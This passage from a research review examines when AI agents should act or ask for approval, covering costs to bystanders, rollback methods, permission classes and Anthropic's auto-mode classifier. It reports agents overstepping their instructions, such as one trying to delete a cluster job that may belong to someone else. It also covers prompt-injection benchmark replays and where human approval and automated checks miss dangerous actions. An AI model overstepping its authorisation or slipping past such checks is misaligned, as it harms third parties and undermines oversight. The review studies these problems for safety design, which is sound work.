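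The last row uses a detection rate of 13.6%, which researchers have measured in people. At that rate, asking is barely worthwhile even when everyone's time is counted, and below about 12% it is no longer worthwhile.

Two other papers derive much the same rule. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) says an agent should escalate when doing so costs less than the probability of error times the loss, which is the rule above with a perfect approver (d = 1). *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that survive review, and its condition matches the rule above except for the symbols. Both formulas use a single figure for the loss, so whether the agent should escalate depends on whose losses the operator includes in that figure.

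### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats d and c as fixed, but both depend on how often agents ask. In the simulations of *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), asking more often helps until the reviewer tires and lets more of the dangerous actions through. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and can only get worse, and every result uses the same 125 actions, so the overall pattern is more credible than the exact numbers. In real code review, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers came to approve more of the agents' code while commenting 28% less, although some of that may be justified trust. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends concentrating a fixed amount of human attention on fewer cases.

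A prompt can cause more delay when several agents are waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models a person who can answer at most one question at a time, so each question may delay the answers to others. It shows that scoring each task separately cannot, in general, produce the best order for answering the questions. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in the price of a reviewer's time, so a check that is usually worthwhile may not be when the reviewer is busy.

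The rule leaves out some drawbacks of asking. An approver may refuse a correct action, or leave a prompt unread all morning, so that the attendees hear about the change three hours later than they could have. The rule also treats everyone's minutes as equally valuable, and it uses averages, which can hide a small chance of a very large loss. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) addresses large losses by setting a separate limit on the probability that the loss exceeds an unacceptable level.

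Finally, the rule considers one action at a time, while an agent's errors can spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has a formula for choosing a, the share of actions that an agent takes without review:

cost per action = c(1 − a) + h · a · (1 + βa)

Here h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action and β sets how strongly errors spread. The formula assumes a perfect approver, so reviewed actions do no harm. With the book's illustrative β of 1.5 and the calendar figures, h is 0.1 minutes if only the principal's loss counts, and reviewing half of the moves minimizes the total loss. If everyone's loss counts, h is 2.1 minutes, and reviewing all of them minimizes it. So the possibility that errors will spread gives the principal a reason of their own to check some moves, but fewer than the attendees would want.

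### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out an early version of the choice between acting and asking. The software estimates the probability p(G) that the user has a particular goal G, such as scheduling a meeting. The expected utility of acting is then

p(G) · u(act, G) + (1 − p(G)) · u(act, not G)

where u is the value of each outcome. The same calculation for asking and for doing nothing typically gives two thresholds. Below the lower one the software does nothing, between them it asks, and above the upper one it acts.

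Horvitz defines these values by what is good for the user, but counting other people's time can change whether an agent should ask first. Suppose the calendar agent always gets a correct answer when it asks. If only the principal's 2 minutes count, it should act without asking once it is more than 87.5% sure. If all 42 minutes count, it should do so only above 99.4%. An agent that is wrong one time in 20 is 95% sure, so it should act without asking if only the principal's time counts, but ask first if everyone's does.

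Ignoring costs to other people was reasonable for LookOut, Horvitz's test program. LookOut read an incoming email, guessed whether the user wanted to schedule something, and filled in an appointment that the user could edit before saving. A wrong guess mostly wasted a moment of the user's time. If an agent sends the invitation itself, a wrong guess wastes the time of everyone invited. *Proactive Service Agents* updates the framework for agents that use tools, and its list of costs includes interruptions, questions, rollback and privacy, but not outsiders' lost time.

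Current language models seem to give other people little weight as well. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of short scenarios designed to differ in one feature. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Making the result visible to other people changed the rate by between −17 and +2 points. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a result can be visible to people without costing them anything. The benchmark also tested each feature with only three families of scenarios, and some of the reversibility pairs differed in other ways too.

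### Correct actions use up time too

An approval prompt can prevent only mistakes. Suppose an agent moves 100 meetings, 5 of them wrongly. Each wrong move takes up 40 minutes of the attendees' combined time, or 200 minutes in total. Each of the 95 correct moves takes up 10 minutes, or 950 in total, because attendees have to read the notice and adjust their plans. A perfect approver would save the 200 minutes lost to wrong moves but not the 950 spent on correct ones. The principal could refuse a correct move to spare the attendees, but has no reason to if they wanted the move.

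A more accurate agent could make things worse for the attendees. If it never made a mistake and the principal trusted it with five times as many moves, the attendees would lose 5,000 minutes instead of 1,150.

Baltes and colleagues describe a similar problem in software security. The curl project, which maintains a tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 because unfounded AI-generated reports took too much of its reviewers' time. By October its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, found that reports of invented flaws had largely stopped, but accurate AI-assisted reports kept arriving in large numbers, often hundreds of lines long. On the Linux kernel's security list, different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Each person could have checked their report carefully, found it correct and still sent a duplicate. Limits or charges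 on the number of actions can reduce this workload for reviewers, but checking whether each action is correct cannot.

### Approval is not consent

The principal's approval does not show that the affected people agree. Someone can give up their own claim to an undisturbed afternoon, but not a colleague's. Comparing total gains and losses does not settle the matter either. A correct move worth 50 minutes to the principal produces a net gain even if the attendees lose 40, but the attendees are still worse off, and nobody compensates them.

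People impose small costs on one another all day without asking, and an office could hardly function if every change of plan needed five people's approval. Colleagues put up with these costs partly because they expect to impose similar ones themselves. But people developed this tolerance when moving a meeting took some effort, and it may not extend to an agent that moves fifty. Reciprocity is also a weaker reason for not asking strangers, such as a supplier or someone waiting in a queue, who may never get to do the same in return.

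People can more easily consent to a rule than to each action under it. A team might agree, for example, that agents may move internal meetings once a week with a day's notice. The proposal to have reviewers help write a project's requirements works the same way. Paying people afterwards is a poorer substitute for consent when the harm involves someone's rights. Faivre and Cen suggest that privacy loss and discrimination may be poorly suited to taxation. If an agent's notice reveals a colleague's medical appointment, a fee does not make the disclosure acceptable.

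### Pricing actions as an insurer would

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes to price each action that has outside effects before the agent takes it. For every such action, a contract names a safer substitute in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The toll is the extra risk of acting:

toll = risk(loss if the agent acts) − risk(loss if it uses the safe substitute)

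The agent starts with a budget, and before each action, software estimates an upper limit for the toll. If the remaining budget covers that limit, the software deducts it and lets the action run. Otherwise, the agent has to use the substitute, ask a person or stop. The total toll stays within the budget as long as none of the upper limits was too low. Because the toll depends on cumulative exposure, an operator can't reduce it by splitting a large action into small ones. An operator might still avoid it by opening new sessions or acting through another agent, unless the contract counts all the sessions and agents together.

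For the calendar agent, suppose the toll equals the expected loss and the safe substitute, a draft notice, causes no loss. A budget of 100 minutes then covers 47 moves if the toll counts everyone's losses (2.1 minutes per move), but 1,000 if it counts only the principal's (0.1 minutes per move).

The contract determines which losses count. An insurer has reason to price the losses it may have to pay for. Nobody is likely to claim for eight minutes, so a commercial toll could leave out most of Lx. The paper claims only that the gate keeps tolls within a budget, and explicitly does not claim that tolls improve outcomes.

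A toll that included Lx would require an estimate of it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, nobody has yet measured the harm per unreviewed action, or how far errors spread, for agents in actual use. An operator can see how many notices its agent sent but not what people did when they read them, and people rarely record losing a few minutes. Operators also have a reason to guess low, and recipients would have a reason to guess high if the toll were paid to them.

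The ask-or-act rule sometimes needs only a rough figure for Lx, because the operator just has to know whether it is above a threshold. With the calendar figures and an approver who catches half of the errors, asking is worthwhile once other people stand to lose more than 8 minutes in total, which is less than two minutes for each of the five affected attendees. With an approver who catches only 13.6% of the errors, the threshold rises to about 35 minutes, or seven minutes each, and the operator would need to know much more about what the attendees do when a meeting moves.

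## Laboratory tests of undo, and permission classes built on it

An operator can rarely find out what attendees lose when an agent moves their meeting. Testing whether the agent can undo its changes is much easier, and several research groups did so in 2026.

### How an agent undoes its work

The simplest undo method is a *snapshot*, a copy of the state that the software saves before the agent acts and restores if something goes wrong. OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), uses the version-control program Git to take a snapshot at every step that changes files. Its undo command restores the files that differ from the snapshot.

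An *inverse action* reverses a single change, for example by deleting a file the agent created. It often needs information that the original action destroyed. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The setting then contains only the 60, so an undo works only if the software recorded the 30 beforehand. The researchers asked a language model for 600 changes to an agent's own software, each with a way to undo it. Of the 478 changes that worked as intended, 197 (41%) had an undo that failed when tested from a range of starting states. Asked to repair those undos with the same set of commands, the model repaired none. A richer set of commands fixed 142 of the 143 undos that needed one.

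Restoring a saved copy is also more dependable than having a model write an undo afterwards. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), researchers changed an agent's prompt, hid the old version and asked a model to write the undo. The model's undo did not bring back the agent's earlier behaviour, but restoring a saved copy of the prompt did. Neither method could reverse what the changed agent had already done to its users.

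A *saga* handles a long job that includes steps nobody can erase. *Revisable by Design* traces the idea to a 1987 paper on databases by Garcia-Molina and Salem. Each step has a compensating step, and if the job fails partway, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. An agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't find a car would cancel the hotel, then the flight, and pay any fees. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensating step also needs permission, can fail, and might not reverse every outside consequence. For example, the hotel may have turned another guest away while it held the room.

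Someone also has to work out the compensating steps. SagaLLM, an earlier framework, prompts a language model for them, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model may hallucinate a step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

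The alternative is to delay whatever other people would see. *Cordon* (2026) lets an agent change local files, which the software can roll back, but holds messages and issue tracker updates until a separate decision is made to release them. For recipients, this is better than any undo, because a notice that is never sent takes none of their time.

### From GoEx to the rollback systems of 2026

Most of these systems came after *GoEx*, in which Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed that an agent carry out a task first and the user then check the result and either keep it or undo it. They argued that people find it easier to judge an outcome than to read the code that will produce it. For actions that can't be undone, they proposed *damage confinement*, which limits what the agent can reach. For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send any.

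They judge acceptable damage by the user's appetite for risk, suggesting that a user may tolerate an agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but not one with access to a bank account. The people at the wrong address have no say in this. One of the paper's examples of an undo is deleting a Slack message, which a colleague may already have read.

GoEx keeps a table of actions and their inverses. If an action is not in the table, the software asks a language model to write the inverse, and then records whether it worked so that the same mistake does not happen twice. For databases, the user chooses between two methods:

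- *Reversal* makes the change at once and relies on an inverse that the model writes. Other people can keep using the database, but the inverse may not work as expected.
- *Versioning* leaves the change provisional until the user confirms or cancels it. The undo is guaranteed, but other users may have to wait.

The more dependable undo can therefore take up other people's time even if nobody uses it. *Cassette-Editor* (2026), a media editor that a person and an agent share, has a similar drawback because it blocks the person's own edits and undo commands until the agent finishes or pauses.

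Later systems let the agent itself use undo. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the workspace files and the model's context (the text it is working from) at each decision. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point and try another route, with notes on what failed. On a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks, this worked better than continuing from the current state, starting again, or having a safety model review each action. But it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If an abandoned attempt files a support ticket and the next attempt files another, the support staff get both. The benchmark scores only whether the agent completed each task and how far it got through a checklist, so the extra ticket would not lower the agent's score.

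*Revisable by Design* also treats the time an agent has spent as a sunk cost and excludes it from the model. That is reasonable when deciding whether to roll back an action, because the time is gone either way, but less reasonable when deciding whether to let the agent act, because nobody has lost any time yet.

Rollback is still uncommon in the research literature. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) catalogues eight ways an agent's external effects can go wrong. It leaves to future work a model comparing the cost of these failures with the cost of compensating for them.

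### Classes R0 to R4

In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi published a scheme that sorts agents' actions into five classes by how fully someone can recover from them and suggests a permission for each class.

| Class | Recovery | Suggested permission |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The principal can put back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen changed | Act, then notify |
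| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act autonomously |

An action's most serious effect determines its class, and any action the software does not recognise goes into R4. The class can depend on the details of the request, so one tool may appear in several classes. The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested is simpler than the table suggests. It asks before any action in R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to whatever rules the agent already has. It makes no backups and can only require that the operator has made one.

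They classified 536 tools on 20 servers, of which 333 have no outside effect. They put 31 of the other 203 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. On these figures, exact restoration is possible for only about 15% of the tools that have an outside effect. But the labels are drafts that they produced with AI assistance.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 kept their draft label. Disagreement was greatest in R1, where an agent may act before telling anyone. Sufi kept only 1 of the 31 tools in that class and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. The paper attributes the differences partly to assumptions about whether outsiders see a change and who can reverse it. A single reviewer who is also an author, working from AI suggestions, can't establish which labels are right. Still,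 if changing those assumptions can remove nearly every tool from R1, an operator should check them before letting an agent act on an R1 label.

### When someone else has worked in the meantime

The part of the study that matters most for affected parties tests the danger that restoring a saved file erases later work. An agent edits a file, a colleague then edits it too, and the software undoes the agent's change. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of doing this:

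- *Restoring a snapshot* puts back the whole file as it was before the agent's edit.
- *A guarded undo* restores the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did. Otherwise it defers, which means that it leaves the file alone for a person to sort out.
- *A three-way merge* compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's edit.

Restoring the snapshot, the guarded undo and the merge all worked when nobody had made a later edit. When a colleague had, restoring the snapshot erased the colleague's work in all eight cases, including four where the colleague had edited a different paragraph and the agent's mistake could have been corrected without touching their work. The guarded undo deferred in all eight. The merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in the four cases where the two had edited different paragraphs, and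 deferred in the four where they had edited the same line.

The researchers found the same problem in Git and in SQLite, a common database program. In Git, the agent saved a change to a project's history, and a contributor then saved another. The standard undo command removes the latest change, so it removed the contributor's change from the history and left the agent's, although the contributor's file was still on disk. In SQLite, the agent created a table and someone added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action deleted the table along with the row.

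| What happened after the agent acted | Simple undo returned to the starting state | Simple undo kept the later work | Guarded undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague edited another paragraph | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Deferred and kept the work, 4 of 4 |
| Colleague edited the same line | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Deferred and kept the work, 4 of 4 |
| Contributor saved a change in Git | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Deferred and kept the work, 2 of 2 |
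| Someone added a row in SQLite | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Deferred and kept the work, 2 of 2 |

After the undo in the SQLite test, the database matched its starting state exactly but someone's data was gone, so an operator can't test an undo just by comparing the state before and after. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test should check separately whether the mistake is gone and whether later work has survived. OpenDev's undo command restores files that differ from a snapshot, so it appears to carry the same risk for any edits a person has made since the snapshot.

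These were small tests with invented text, and the four file cases in each row differ only in character set and line endings. But the result follows from how a snapshot works, so it doesn't need a large sample. No real colleagues took part, so the tests can't measure how often a colleague edits a file between an agent's mistake and the undo, or how many hours of work that colleague loses. The edits also came one after another, so the tests don't cover someone typing while the undo runs.

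Deferring is clearly better for the colleague than losing their work, but it leaves the mistake in the file for someone to deal with, quite possibly the colleague. Even a perfect merge doesn't undo all the harm. *Baseline* (2025), which describes a way of versioning data, defines *selective undo* as producing the state that would have existed if the unwanted operation had never happened but all the later ones had. It notes that later operations may depend on the one being removed. If the colleague spent an hour building on the agent's wrong paragraph, the software can keep what they wrote, but that text may no longer be useful.

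### The same action can be restorable in one place and not in another

Other experiments in the study, which involved no second person, show that a tool's name is a poor guide to whether its effects can be undone. After an ordinary save in Git, the usual undo restored everything the researchers measured. But if the user was partway through merging two versions of a project, it lost the record of the unfinished merge. In SQLite, an update took effect before the tool reported back, so a later rollback had nothing to cancel. Writing the old values back worked, provided that someone had recorded them and nobody had changed the row since.

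The browser tests checked whether reopening a tab that an agent had closed would restore text a person had typed into the page. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The researchers automated Safari differently, so the browser itself may not be the cause. In all three browsers, text in an unsaved rich-text editor was lost, but text came back if the page had saved a copy after every keystroke. The draft registry puts closing the browser in R3, while the reviewer chose R4. Even R3 would be too strict for the tested conditions in which the text came back in full.

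Calendar permissions have a similar problem. An agent uses the same tool to move a reminder that only its principal can see and to move a meeting with eight people, so a permission class based only on the tool would give both actions the same permission.

### What tools declare about themselves

An agent's software often has little information about a tool beyond what the tool's supplier declares. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets suppliers attach four yes-or-no hints about whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with an open world of outside entities. If a supplier leaves the hints out, the agent's software should assume the riskier answer to each. In a post on these hints, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project warns that software must not rely on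 them unless they come from a trusted supplier, because a tool labeled read-only can still delete files.

Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into their own classes and compared the results with their draft labels. They could make this comparison for 481 tools, and the class differed from the label for 118 of them. The hints gave a stricter class in 85 cases and a looser one in 33. For 61 tools, the difference would affect whether the agent had to ask for approval. Under the hints, the agent would act without asking for 20 tools whose draft label required approval, and would ask for 41 tools when the draft label did not require it. Because the labels are drafts, these figures measure disagreement, not error. However, no combination of hints can produce R2, because no hint covers compensation.

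There is no hint for the number of people a tool's action will reach, either. The open-world hint comes closest, but the project describes it mainly as a reason to be careful with what the tool returns. The destructive hint could even work against affected parties, because the project recommends marking tools that only add things as non-destructive. Suppose a company's internal tool adds tickets to colleagues' queues, and the company treats its own network as a closed world. With both hints set accordingly, Waghmare and Sufi's conversion gives R1, so the agent could notify its principal only after filing the tickets, which the colleagues would still have to read.

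### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many prompts their rules would cause by applying them to 2,158 recorded runs from two existing benchmarks. One tests agents against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The other simulates customer service. They focused on a rule called the *session guard*. Once the agent has read data in a session, this rule assigns to R4 any action that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They compared it with a simpler rule that separates reading from writing.

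Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the session guard would have prompted for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times, so the finer classes did not reduce prompts as the researchers had hoped they might. In 29 runs where an attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible, the guard would have prompted before that action every time, and the simpler rule 18 times. All 11 extra cases depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out, rather than as ordinary reading. The researchers left out another 18 successful attacks because they could not link them to a particular action.

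A replay can't show how a person would have responded to the prompts. The recordings continue past points where someone might have refused, and they all come from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. The replay measures how often the approver would be interrupted and how many attacks would reach an approver, but it doesn't count the time of anyone affected by the actions. A rule that spared outsiders a lot of work would therefore score no better than one that didn't.

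The replay also shows what may happen when an operator makes more actions restorable. If the software saves a private file before the agent adds to it, the change can move to R1 and no longer needs a prompt. Fifteen recorded actions qualified, and restoring the file would have worked in all 15 simulated cases. But 14 of them came from runs in which an attacker had planted instructions, so nearly all the removed prompts were in sessions where a person had good reason to look at what the agent was doing.

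### Notices that do not affect the class

By convention, Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental notices when they classify a change. This is hard to reconcile with R1, because outsiders usually see a change through a notice.

The practical argument for the convention is that shared software notifies someone about almost everything. If every notice counted as a disclosure, many everyday actions would fall into R4, and agents would have to ask about all of them. The drawback is that the convention would let the calendar agent move the eight-person meeting first and notify its principal later.

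The difficulty comes from using one scale for both the permanence and the size of an effect. The classes measure permanence, and a notice that takes five people eight minutes each has a permanent but small effect. Ignoring the notice puts the move in R1, which is too lenient, while counting it as a disclosure puts it in R4, which is too strict. R2 covers effects with a bounded cost, but it requires only the principal, not the attendees, to accept what remains after compensation. Waghmare and Sufi say that the boundary needs clearer guidance, and that reversibility should not replace judgments about severity or authority, because even a compensable action can use up people's time.

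### Twelve action classes for financial services

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes twelve classes of action, ordered mainly by reversibility. They range from reading and analysis to moving money, filing regulatory reports, changing access rights and creating further agents. Each bank would list the classes an agent may and may not use.

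The draft puts opening a pull request in the fifth class, internal writing, along with case notes and tickets, and labels that class reversible. It puts merging the code in the next class, which it labels "semi-reversible". This order makes sense for the code, but the reverse would be closer to right for the reviewers, who do most of their work before the merge. The draft reports that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-produced, human-reviewed pull requests a week. It labels the fourth class, which includes escalating a case to someone, "fully reversible", although the person who receives the case has to read it.

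This may not matter much inside a bank, which pays its own reviewers, but the same label in an open-source project would let an agent freely use volunteers' time.

The draft covers effects on other people in the "modifiers" that accompany each agent's profile, not in the action classes. The six modifiers include customer and market impact, and *population scope*, the range of parties that the system affects. A bank could use the modifiers to record that an agent creates work for outsiders.

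### POLAR's graded score

*POLAR* replaces classes with a score between 0 and 1. A person, the *curator*, writes a table in advance that says how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before the agent acts, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action, and scores each step:

- An exact inverse scores w, the curator's confidence in the entry.
- An inverse that works only under certain conditions scores w if the conditions hold, and otherwise 0.
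- A compensating action scores w × (1 − loss), where the curator sets the loss for something like a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses something up for good, or that has an external side effect, scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the lowest score in it, and the software blocks any action that scores below 0.80. With full confidence (w = 1), a cancellation with a loss of 0.15 scores 0.85 and goes ahead, but one with a loss of 0.25 scores 0.75 and is blocked.

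A curator could include other people's losses in the loss figure, but the paper's examples are a fee and an entry in an audit trail. Small losses also never add up, because a sequence of actions gets the lowest score of any action in it. If moving a meeting scores 0.85, fifty such moves also score 0.85. Yet even a small external side effect scores 0, so sending one person a short notice scores the same as sending thousands of people a long one.

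In tests on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service, POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models often did worse, and one model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure whether the agent completed the customer's task and, according to the paper, do not directly measure prevented harm. They suggest that refusing whatever can't be undone also hurts customers whose legitimate requests the agent turns down.

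### Where each scheme could record a cost to others

| Scheme | Where a cost to other people could appear | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol hints | The open-world hint | Colleagues inside a closed system |
| R0 to R4 (Waghmare and Sufi) | R4 for intended disclosure; R3 for changes to access or availability | Time spent on incidental notices |
| Twelve classes (Hsu and colleagues) | The modifiers for customer and market impact and for population scope | Differences between one action and another |
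| *POLAR* | The curator's loss figure, or a score of 0 for an external side effect | The number of people affected, and repeated small losses |

Population scope is the only entry that directly concerns how many people an agent affects, and it describes the agent's whole deployment. Like most of the formal penalties for side effects, these schemes have no quantity that rises with each additional person who has to react to a particular action.

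## Experiments and usage records on human approval and automated checks

A permission class determines when an agent has to ask for approval, but asking protects people only if whoever answers the prompt notices a problem. Most of the public figures on whether people notice problems come from Anthropic, which records how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default. This mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check.

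### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Before the change, Anthropic compared the check with people, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

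The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The reported counts overlap as follows.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Asking the tester as well would have stopped six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's detection rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. The decline is still consistent with approval fatigue. In the calendar example, a prompt was worthwhile only if the detection rate was at least about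 12%, so at these rates it would be worth asking early in a session but not after 50 prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command put none of their own work at risk. Developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode refused, and a check that refused every command would have caught all the bad ones. The gap is wide enough that auto mode is probably better at stopping commands of this kind, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often people catch an agent's mistakes in general. The experiment also did not test whether anyone would refuse an action that is easy to undo but wastes hours of a colleague's time.

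### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets some actions run without a check, including file searches and other read-only actions, edits inside the project, and actions covered by narrow rules that the user has set. Everything else goes to a *classifier*, a language model that allows or blocks each action. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project.

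The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of harmful ones. Because the 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

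As Anthropic first described it, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision, or tool results, which might contain an attacker's hidden instructions. An action counts as authorised only if the user's own words cover it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting branches from a shared server. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent.

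The default rules block four groups of actions:

- destroying data or sending it outside;
- weakening security, for example by switching off logging;
- relying on code, credentials or services that the agent has no reason to trust;
- bypassing review or affecting others.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared computing cluster and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's.

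When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no one is available to answer. Auto mode does not allow some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, however the user words the request. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

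These rules protect other people's property better than their time. Deleting a stranger's job is a clear violation, but moving a meeting at the user's request probably is not, because the user authorised it. If the calendar tool returned the list of eight attendees, the classifier as first described would not receive it. A later version checks whether a pull request's destination is public, private or trusted, but Anthropic added that check to stop confidential code from leaking, not to limit reviewers' workload.

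Users can still require an approval prompt for particular actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of letting Claude read a calendar but requiring approval before it sends an invitation. In Claude Code, such permission rules run before the classifier, so they continue to apply in auto mode.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic had also announced auto mode as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's published test data covers only Claude Code. Much of a coding agent's work stays inside a project, whereas a general assistant is more likely to send invitations or edit shared documents, so the results may not carry over to the apps whose actions affect the most people.

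### What people approve

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. They reject 39% of the plans the agent writes before starting work. Anthropic thinks this is because people approve prompts by reflex but read plans. That is plausible, but most of the approved actions may have been fine, and the same caveat applies to the earlier figure. The experiment is better evidence of inattention because the right answer was known.

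A plan also differs from a prompt in its timing. The user sees it before the agent starts work, so rejecting it wastes little effort, and they may reject it just because they prefer another approach. The 39% figure therefore does not measure how often people notice a harmful step. If a plan stated that the agent would move an eight-person meeting, it could help the people affected, because the user could object before anyone received a notice.

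By June 2026, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips all permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave the user too little information, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. All the reports involve damage, so they can't show how often prompts work.

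*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that users also review poorly because they have to do their own work while supervising the agent. The AI search company Perplexity shares Anthropic's concern about poor review and has named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

People also give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But people who stay for 750 sessions may differ from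 those who leave, and may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

Stepping in later works reasonably well for a file on the user's own computer, but less well for the calendar agent, which may already have sent notices.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 or more out of 10, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

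These are shares of only the flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say what share of manual or auto mode sessions its systems flag. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Flagged cases of serious harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The result is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

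On the severity scale, a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. That is reasonable, since such an action usually does not affect other people. A 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 means irreversible harm across a whole company. None of these published examples is a reversible action that affects other people. The grader might give the moved meeting a 1 or a 2, but the score would be well below the 7 needed to count in the main comparison.

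Anthropic reports one result that is relevant to other people's workload. Among team and enterprise customers, users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic presents this as a benefit, and it may well be one for those users, but someone has to review the extra requests. These users chose to adopt auto mode, so it may not have caused the whole increase.

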